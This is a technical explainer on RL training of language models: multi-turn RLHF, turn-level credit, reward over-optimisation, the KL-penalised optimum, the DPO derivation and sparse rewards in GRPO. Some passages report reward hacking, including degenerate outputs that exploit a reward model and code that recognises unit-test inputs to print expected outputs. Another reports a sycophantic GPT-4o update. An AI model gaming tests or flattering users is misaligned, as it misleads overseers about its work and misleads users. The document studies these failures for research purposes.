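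| What training optimises | Histories from a dataset | Histories from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| The last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| A reply at any turn, scored by the finished conversation | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds about 2.7 points, and the two together add about 5. With 500 test conversations, a win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2 points, so the separate gains are only suggestive. The pattern across turns is more informative, since REFUEL does worse than last-reply training on dataset histories at the first turn (55.2% against 60.0%) but much better by the fifth (58.6% against 48.4%).

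Some of the benefit remains even when the user's questions don't depend on the assistant's replies. Gao and colleagues also ran a version with fixed questions from a dataset, and REFUEL still beat last-reply training on the model's own histories, with win rates of 79.6% against 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% against 80.2% on another. The assistant's earlier answers stay in its context, so they affect its later answers even when the questions are fixed.

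Shani and colleagues compared single-turn RLHF, which uses feedback on individual turns, with multi-turn RLHF, which uses feedback on complete conversations. They trained models to act as a teacher and discover how a simulated student liked to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences in place of human raters. The multi-turn teacher beat the single-turn teacher in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. Gemini Ultra also judged these comparisons, so they measure how well each teacher matched Gemini Ultra's preferences, not whether a real student would learn more.

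Shani and colleagues instructed the single-turn raters in this experiment to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. In another baseline, the program continued the conversation from each candidate reply and labelled the replies by how those continuations ended, which amounts to estimating Q-values in advance. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59% of comparisons against that baseline, according to a smaller judge model. The researchers suggest that such estimates go out of date as the policy changes, because the value of asking a question depends on what the model will do with the answer. Their multi-turn method has a critic that predicts one value per turn, but the comparisons with single-turn training also change the feedback, so they don't isolate the critic's contribution.

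*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply by the average score of several simulated continuations of the conversation, usually cut off after a few turns. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. One test case closely resembles the World Cup example. A user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply provides the function immediately but includes several choices the user didn't request, such as deleting common words, while the other asks what the user wants. A reward for immediate helpfulness is higher for the first reply, whereas the reward based on simulated continuations is much higher for the second.

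Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way with PPO and DPO. The trained model solved 16.5% of conversational maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model prompted to ask questions. On document editing, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. The study compared it with the untrained model and a prompted one, but not with a model trained on immediate rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of accounting for later turns. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but its accuracy at recognising when a direct answer was enough fell from 90% to 72%.

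### Whether a simulated user is too narrow

Almost all of this training relies on a language model playing the user. Sceptics can object that the assistant then learns to do well with one program, which behaves much more predictably than people do. In the World Cup example, a simulated user who always answers questions raises the return for asking to 0.9, even if a quarter of real users would leave when asked.

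Suh and colleagues tested this objection. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, using one score per conversation from two language-model judges, and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user. The other was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

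The assistant trained with the role-player improved, but part of its gain depended on cooperative users. In conversations with the role-player, it scored 88.5 out of 100, 20 points above the untrained assistant. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored 72.9, 12 points above the untrained assistant, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain on a benchmark of real user requests, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did help.

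These results support the objection to role-played users, but they show that data from real people can fix much of the problem. They don't rule out role-played users, because Wu and colleagues used one and still found gains with real people. The two studies used different assistants, algorithms and rewards, any of which could explain the difference. Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes, and data from users of older chatbots can't guarantee that.

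A problem with a narrow environment can still be RL. CartPole is a standard RL task, and it is far narrower than a conversation. The objection is about whether the learned behaviour transfers, which roboticists also struggle with when they train in simulation.

### Agents that use tools

A tool-using agent writes a search query or a command, a program runs it, and the output enters the context for the next turn. The reward is usually an automatic score for the finished task, as in RLVR. Like simulated users, a fixed set of tools is a narrow environment, but a compiler behaves the same way in training as in use, so the mismatch between the two is smaller. A mismatch can still appear when websites change or the agent is given a tool it never trained with.

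The simplest method treats the whole run as one long response. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) defines multi-turn GRPO so that every token the model generates in a run gets the same advantage. It also counts a run's reward once per turn when computing the group average. Suppose one run succeeds in two turns, with a reward of 1, and another fails after eight, with a reward of 0. The average is then 0.2, instead of the 0.5 it would be if each run counted once. After dividing by the standard deviation, the successful run gets an advantage of +2 and the failed one −0.5, instead of +1 and −1.

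*RTPO* (2026) explains why a shared advantage is a poor guide to any particular turn. For a turn with state s and action a, the run's reward minus the average splits into three parts:

R − E[R] = ( E[R|s] − E[R] ) + ( E[R|s, a] − E[R|s] ) + ( R − E[R|s, a] )

In another example with made-up numbers, an agent succeeds half the time. A lucky search raises its chance of success to 0.8, a careless click lowers it to 0.6, and the agent then succeeds anyway. Training gives every action in the run the same credit, +0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = +0.5, so it reinforces the click even though the click itself contributed −0.2.

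With plain REINFORCE, the run's advantage is a noisy but unbiased signal for a single turn, because the other two parts average to zero over many runs. *RTPO* therefore goes too far in concluding that it is not a valid signal. The noise can still make learning harder. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) shows that turns where the choice of action hardly matters add variance to the gradient but no expected signal, so a long run with few real decisions is especially hard to learn from.

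One remedy is to compare actions taken in the same situation. GiGPO, a method described in *Drowning in Routine*, does this by grouping turns from different runs that share a state, and it needs no critic. Two runs can share a state even when their transcripts differ, for example when they reach the same web page by different routes. *RTPO* notes, however, that runs often diverge until few comparable states remain.

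A turn-level critic is the classical alternative. When a turn brings no reward, the critic estimates its contribution as γV(s′) − V(s), the change in predicted success. With γ = 1 and accurate predictions of 0.8 before the careless click and 0.6 after it, the click gets −0.2. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), AgentPRM trains its critic by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next one, and SWEET-RL gives its critic information the agent doesn't have. *VETTA* (2026) uses one small critic to predict values for both turns and tokens.

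The evidence for turn-level credit is stronger than the evidence for a critic. *CAPO* (2026) finds that recent studies, including work on GiGPO and critic-based methods, show benefits from more localised feedback. *Drowning in Routine* adds that the developers of Turn-PPO, a critic-based method, found multi-turn GRPO unstable and blamed its uniform advantages. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* also describes ITPO, which infers credit for each turn without a separate critic and matched trained critics in tutoring and recommendation with a fraction of the computation. The tasks in these studies differ too much to give a single figure for the benefit of turn-level credit. Yang and colleagues write only that critics are "sometimes argued" to help on long tasks.

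### Which parts of classical RL return

Conversations and tool use bring back actions that affect later states, random transitions that the learner doesn't know, hidden information, and the problem of reaching the right states. Gao and colleagues' guarantee for REFUEL depends on two kinds of coverage. The training policy must give enough probability to the good policy's replies, and it must visit the states that the good policy would visit. With a single turn, the second condition holds automatically because every policy gets the same prompts.

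Conversations and tool use can bring back the long horizons of classical RL, depending on what counts as an action. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a conversation could easily involve more than 10,000 token-level actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in RL's best-known successes. Most chatbot conversations are very short when counted in turns. Suh and colleagues set a limit of five user turns, which covered 91% of the conversations in their dataset. Long tool-using tasks can require many more turns.

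Intermediate rewards are optional. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant on ratings of every turn. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), by contrast, reveals a question piece by piece and checks only whether the model finally answers correctly or, when a piece is missing, declines to answer.

These agents still start as capable pretrained models, whereas classical RL starts with an untrained policy. Training can still go back to an earlier turn if the user is simulated or the program can restore the tool's state, but this isn't possible with live users or websites. Each episode still ends with the conversation, and the next starts from a new prompt, so the objective doesn't include any effect on whether the user comes back.

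## The learned reward, the KL penalty and direct preference optimization

The policy gradient works the same way whatever produces the reward, but how far training can usefully go depends on the reward's source. This is Karpathy's main point in *RLHF is just barely RL*, where he imagines training AlphaGo by RLHF. Labellers would pick the Go position they liked better from each pair. A reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would then learn to play moves that led to high-scoring positions.

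Karpathy gives two reasons why such a program would never have become very good. The first is that positions people like are not always winning positions. The second, which he considers much worse, is that the reward model is a huge network trained on only some kinds of position. It will accidentally give very high scores to some unfamiliar bad positions, and an optimiser would quickly find them. The real AlphaGo could keep training because the rules of Go determine the winner without error.

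Karpathy says the same thing happens to language models. After too much RLHF, a model may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the", because the reward model happens to score that text highly. Developers can add these outputs to the reward model's training data, but the policy then learns to produce others, so developers stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He still thinks RLHF is worth doing. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several, so comparisons provide guidance that written examples can't.

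### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Over-optimisation means the score used in training keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stops improving or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model also scores well on new prompts, but the scores no longer measure what people want.

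Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The reward was therefore a learned score, as in RLHF.

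In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

RL: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for RL. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger d.

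Gao and colleagues blame most of the decline on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. This is Karpathy's second reason, and their measurements support it. Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so further optimisation would still raise true quality, though inefficiently.

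Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during optimization can raise this limit, though. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under their assumptions, doing so k times adds b d log k to the final score. Taken literally, the formula then gives a peak that is k times higher and occurs at k times the original d. That is surely too optimistic for large k, and they expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but it suggests that repairing the reward model achieves more than Karpathy allows.

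More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which increases its square root by only 40%. Once K exceeds log M by much, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy.

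Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0% and √M only 80.3%. The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for √(log M) over log M. They selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference model instead of training a policy, and they list human labels and policy training as future work.

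Neither study can test Karpathy's other reason, that people may prefer the wrong thing, because both define the gold model's score as the truth. Lambert describes an experiment closer to real RLHF, in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer came with gains in the other's. But if the raters shared a bias, both reward models would have learned it, and the experiment would not detect it.

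An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 may be an example of this. The updated model validated nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew it after three days. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on the company's own metrics. He says elsewhere that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it favours supportive answers too much and accurate ones too little.

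### A poor reward is still a reward

Karpathy's argument shows that RLHF can't be pushed as far as AlphaGo's training could, but it doesn't show that RLHF isn't RL. A Go program trained on people's opinions of board positions would play worse than AlphaGo, but it would still be an RL agent.

RL agents exploited badly chosen rewards long before RLHF, and Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of reward models as a special case of this well-documented problem. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model, whereas traditional RL rewards are meant to capture the task completely. The reward in a board game does capture the task completely, because the rules define winning. But if a robot has to tidy a room, somebody has to write a formula for tidiness, and the robot may find a way to score well without tidying. The important distinction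 is therefore between exact and approximate rewards, and classical RL has both.

Karpathy suggested in 2024 that better rewards would allow "actual RL" on language models, but that it was hard to find an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. In December 2025, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he pointed to RLVR, whose "objective (non-gameable) reward functions" allow much longer optimisation than RLHF. According to The RLHF Book, the online text of Lambert's introduction, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on RL for R1, about 5% of what it had used to pretrain the underlying model, and the RL stage of the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs.

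However, "non-gameable" is too strong. A program that compares a final number with the known answer is hard to fool, but a model can pass weak unit tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a joke is funny, so for tasks like that developers still depend on a learned reward, which is why they limit how far the policy can move.

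### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, write π(y) for the policy and π_ref(y) for the reference policy. The objective is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

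π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

The objective then becomes

J = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*.

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which add up to Z = 1.98. Dividing by Z gives the third row of the table. The other rows follow in the same way:

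| β | A | B | C | KL from reference | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.11 | 1.96 |

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. A very large β leaves the policy almost identical to the reference policy, and a β close to zero puts almost all the probability on C. A response that the reference policy never produces has probability zero at every β, whatever its reward.

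The same table can show over-optimisation if we suppose that the reward model scores A and B correctly but is wrong about C, which is really worth 0. The true average value is then the probability of B. It rises from 0.20 to 0.27 as β falls to 1, then drops to 0.19 and 0.04 as β falls further, while the average score keeps climbing. The reward model would have looked reasonable beforehand, because its scores have a correlation of 0.45 with the true values under the reference policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar example, in which the starting model gives two ordinary outputs 49% each and the output that exploits the reward only 2%.

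This example involves no training algorithm. The exact solution to the stated problem already favours the faulty response, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably. Developers can choose a larger β, correct the reward, or stop training before it reaches the optimum. In practice, stopping early may matter more than the penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

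Lambert disagrees and writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found a larger gap between proxy and gold scores with a penalty, but they warn that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

### The optimum as Bayesian inference

The formula for π\* looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In the example, the prior favours A, but the evidence at β = 1 favours C over A by a factor of 7.4. Halving β squares that factor, as if the same evidence had been observed twice.

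Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward would always produce the single top-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A language model should be able to write many different good poems, so maximizing reward alone is the wrong objective. With the penalty, the objective is to match the distribution π\*, which retains some of the original model's variety.

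They support this by comparing methods. RL without a KL penalty produces degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution without RL, gives results comparable to KL-penalised RL. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

Collapse is the end point of RL training without a KL penalty, but developers can stop before reaching it. Gao and colleagues set the explicit KL penalty to zero in most of their RL runs, and the gold score still improved considerably before it fell, partly because PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

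Their most useful idea is to separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can define a target that gives every response with a swear word a weight of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. The developer can decide separately whether to approach that target by training or by discarding bad samples. This separation also helps distinguish two kinds of failure. The target itself can be wrong, as in the example with the faulty score for C, or the policy can be trained too little to reach a good target.

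The formula takes the same form in control problems, so it doesn't separate language models from the rest of RL. If the reference policy gives each of N actions the same probability, KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals log N minus the entropy of π, a measure of how spread out its choices are. Penalising the divergence is then the same as rewarding entropy, and the best policy has probabilities proportional to e^(r/β). This is maximum-entropy RL, which researchers developed outside language modelling. Rafailov and colleagues credit the closed form to that literature in *From r to Q*. Korbak and colleagues trace their view to the control-as-inference framework, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the equivalence a known result there. A CartPole policy trained with an entropy bonus could equally be described as Bayesian inference, but people would still call it RL.

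The Bayesian reading holds for a single response with a fixed score, but it also needs more care once other people or programs respond to the model. Suppose one reply always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on the user. Their average rewards are equal, so the best KL-penalised policy leaves their relative odds unchanged. Reweighting complete conversations by e^(r/β) gives a different answer. At β = 0.5, the first reply has a weight of 7.4 and the second has an average weight of (1 + 54.6)/2 = 27.8. Reweighting favours the second reply because it also raises the probability of a user who produces the reward of 2, which no policy can do.

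### Deriving direct preference optimization

The closed form is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing it. Take the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Z(x) is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

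r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log( π\*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π\*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.68 for A, 0.32 for B and 1.32 for C. Each is the response's reward minus log Z, where log Z is 0.68. C's log-ratio is 2 higher than A's, the same as the difference between their rewards.

The last step is to replace the unknown π\* with the policy being trained and put the difference into the reward model's loss:

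L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

This is the DPO loss. It needs a dataset of preferences and two language models, the trained one and the frozen reference. It doesn't require a separate reward model or sampling during training.

Z(x) cancels only when the feedback compares answers to the same prompt. If users rated each answer from 1 to 5, a model of those ratings would have to predict r itself, and Z(x) would remain. It would also remain if users compared answers to two different prompts. With pairs for one prompt, adding the same constant to every reward for that prompt changes neither the reward model's loss nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio can represent every reward function up to such a constant, so dropping Z(x) loses nothing important.

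To see what the loss does, write r̂(y) for β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the reward that the policy implies. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction

β σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the factor in front sets the size of the step. At the start both implied rewards are zero, so the factor is σ(0) = 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implied reward is 2 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. According to Rafailov and colleagues, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

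Unlike REINFORCE, DPO trains on responses that have already been collected and compared. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO-based RLHF. Whether that holds more generally depends largely on how much the model gains from new samples generated during training.

Over-optimisation persists without a reward model, because the policy still fits a reward to limited preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fits the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. The survey *Reward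 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among finished responses.

### The same loss at the level of tokens

The derivation above treats the whole response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from the token-level MDP and arrive at the same loss. Let V(s) be the best achievable future reward from a prefix s, with the KL penalty subtracted. If token a earns r(s, a) and leads to the prefix s′, then

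V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) e^( (r(s, a) + V(s′)) / β )

This is a Bellman equation, the kind of recursion that classical RL uses to define the value of a state by the values of the states that follow it. The sum over tokens takes the place of the usual choice of the single best action. The optimal policy satisfies

β log( π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Summing this over a complete response cancels the values of all the intermediate prefixes, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the response's total reward minus V at the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that V, so it cancels when they are compared, just as β log Z(x) did. V at the prompt is equal to β log Z(x).

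The "ha" and "ho" example shows what the token view adds. Use the earlier probabilities as the reference policy, again with a reward of 1 for ending in "ha", and set β = 1. Then V is 0.620 after "ha", 0.357 after "ho" and 0.523 at the start, which gives each token the following log-ratio:

| Response | Reward | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ha ha | 1 | +0.097 | +0.380 | +0.477 |
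| ha ho | 0 | +0.097 | −0.620 | −0.523 |
| ho ha | 1 | −0.166 | +0.643 | +0.477 |
| ho ho | 0 | −0.166 | −0.357 | −0.523 |

"Ha ha" and "ho ha" have the same reward and the same sum, but the optimal policy makes an opening "ho" less likely, even in a successful response, because "ho" is a worse way to begin. A single preference label doesn't contain this information. How the sum is split across tokens follows from the probabilities of all the responses taken together, so a model that learned the optimal response distribution exactly would also get the tokens right. With limited data, many splits can fit the labels, and the one a network learns depends on how it generalises.

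Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that trained models learn a useful split. They found that beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses while generating, meaningfully improved on the basic DPO policy. They also prove that any language model's raw outputs are the optimal Q-function for some reward. This holds even for an untrained network with random weights, for which the corresponding reward would be nonsense, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. It does show that a single network can serve as both policy and value function, if training can find the network that corresponds to the desired reward.

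### From the formula to a trained model

The closed form fully specifies the target, but a developer still needs a way to sample from it. One exact method is to sample from the reference policy and accept each response with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-response example, this accepts 27% of samples at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.5. As β falls further, the acceptance rate approaches the reference probability of the best response, which is 10% here but could be tiny for a long proof or a program. Aouad and colleagues used an approximation that took less compute. They reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, so their method can't produce anything outside those samples.

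Generating from π\* one token at a time would avoid the waste. But the next-token probabilities depend on V after each candidate token, and V depends on all the ways the text could continue. The token view therefore turns the intractable sum Z into a value function, which is what a critic in classical RL is trained to estimate.

The alternative is to train a network so that its own probabilities come close to π\*. Since J equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π\*), the gradient that brings π closer to π\* is the same gradient that increases the penalised reward. The procedure can therefore be called either RL or variational inference, the standard name for fitting a simpler distribution to a Bayesian posterior, and the same REINFORCE code works for both. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy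 learns from samples of its own changing distribution. This is true of RLHF with PPO or REINFORCE, but not of DPO on a fixed dataset. A theorem shows that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy under ideal conditions, but it does not show how they will compare on real networks.

Having a formula for the best policy also doesn't take a problem out of RL. A Bellman equation exactly defines the optimal value function of every finite MDP. Chess has such an equation, but it has far too many states to solve, so programs still have to search and learn.

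## A single reward at the end of each response

RLHF and RLVR normally score a response only after the policy has finished writing it. *RED* (2024), a paper on RLHF, describes such rewards as sparse and delayed. RL researchers expect sparse rewards to make learning hard, but "sparse" can mean either that rewards arrive at few time steps or that few attempts earn any reward. A reward model's scores are sparse only in the first sense, because every finished response gets a score.

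### Late rewards and uninformative rewards

A reward can be sparse because it comes late, as in chess, where players learn the result only after dozens of moves. It can also be sparse because it is nearly always the same, so the learner can't tell its better attempts from its worse ones. Chess between two equal players has only the first problem.

In OpenAI's early Universe project, an agent had to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without a pretrained language model to build on. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task. Karpathy, who worked on the project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the attempt came far too early because the reward was too sparse to learn from.

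A pass/fail check can also have both problems. Suppose a model writes four responses to a hard maths problem and all four are wrong. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0, and the gradient estimate is

¼ Σ (0 − 0) ∇log π(y_i|x) = 0

If all four responses to a prompt fail and the baseline is their average reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all four are correct. A baseline taken from other prompts doesn't help much. If that baseline is 0.3, each failed response, with a reward of 0, gets an advantage of −0.3, which makes all four less likely without indicating what would work better.

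Now suppose a reward model scores the same four responses −0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.8. The mean is −0.2 and the advantages are −0.2, +0.3, +0.5 and −0.6, so training favours the third response even though it is wrong. This helps if the score reflects partial progress, but does harm if the reward model just gives higher scores to a confident tone. GRPO can magnify such errors because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two responses that score 1.00 and 1.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two that score 0 and 5.

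The chance that a check gives no signal depends on the model's success rate p. All G responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, that probability is 0.4% if p is 50%, 43% if p is 10% and 92% if p is 1%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that RL cannot improve a model on a question if the model never samples a correct answer to it.

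The reward in RLHF doesn't always come entirely at the end of the response, because a KL penalty is sometimes applied at each token. But that penalty contains no information about the response's quality, which is still scored at the end.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which actions earned a reward. With a single final reward, REINFORCE skips this step and gives every token the response's full advantage. Liu and colleagues confirm that this is a valid policy gradient.

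Karpathy finds it absurd to train on a single reward for a whole response, and in the same interview he describes RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and gets the right answer three times. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. A person would instead look back and decide which parts of the solution had gone well.

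The 97 failures also matter, however. The average reward is 0.03, so each success has an advantage of +0.97 and each failure one of −0.03. Suppose all 100 attempts open with the same pointless detour. Its total credit is

3 × 0.97 − 97 × 0.03 = 0

and training leaves it alone. If the detour appears in two of the successes and 80 of the failures, its total is 2 × 0.97 − 80 × 0.03 = −0.46, and training makes it less likely. Each success rewards its own mistakes, but over enough attempts a harmful step loses more credit than it gains. The estimate is therefore unbiased, although it is noisy.

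Because of this noise, the model can need many responses to learn whether a choice helps. Suppose a model takes a detour half the time, and succeeds 40% of the time with it and 60% without it. With a baseline of 0.5, the detour's average credit is −0.1, but each response gives it either +0.5 or −0.5. It takes about 25 responses just to make the standard error as small as the expected gradient. If the detour lowers the success rate by only 2 percentage points, it takes about 2,500. A long response contains many choices with effects that small, and the model has to learn about all of them from the same rewards.

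A pass/fail result also carries little information. At a success rate of 50% it provides one bit, and at 1% it provides 0.08 bits on average, however many tokens the model wrote. Karpathy is right that this is inefficient, but he told Patel that everything before RL was much worse, because models could only imitate people, whereas RL can find solutions that people might never have thought of.

The unbiasedness applies only to the expected final reward. If a wrong step doesn't reduce the chance of a correct final answer, RLVR doesn't systematically discourage it, so a developer who wants valid reasoning has to reward it directly. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and checked the reasoning for errors with a measure based on first-order logic. Training made the steps more consistent with one another, but this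 didn't guarantee a valid proof or a correct answer.

### The claim that GRPO is supervised learning

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) argues that RLVR as commonly practised is barely RL at all. It argues that two assumptions remove the sequential part of the problem. The first is that the state is just the prompt and the tokens written so far, which are the model's own past actions. The second is that the reward depends only on the finished response and the algorithm spreads it evenly over all the tokens.

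With those assumptions in place, they simplify GRPO in four steps:

1. They drop the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect on performance.
2. They assume that every ratio ρ_t of new to old token probability stays inside the clipping range.
3. Since all the tokens of a response share one advantage, they move it outside the sum over tokens.
4. They separate the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

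If a fraction p of a group is correct, the correct responses have an advantage of A⁺ = √((1 − p)/p) and the incorrect ones A⁻ = −√(p/(1 − p)). Apart from a constant, the gradient for the group is then

Σ_correct (A⁺/|y|) Σ_t ρ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t) + Σ_incorrect (A⁻/|y|) Σ_t ρ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

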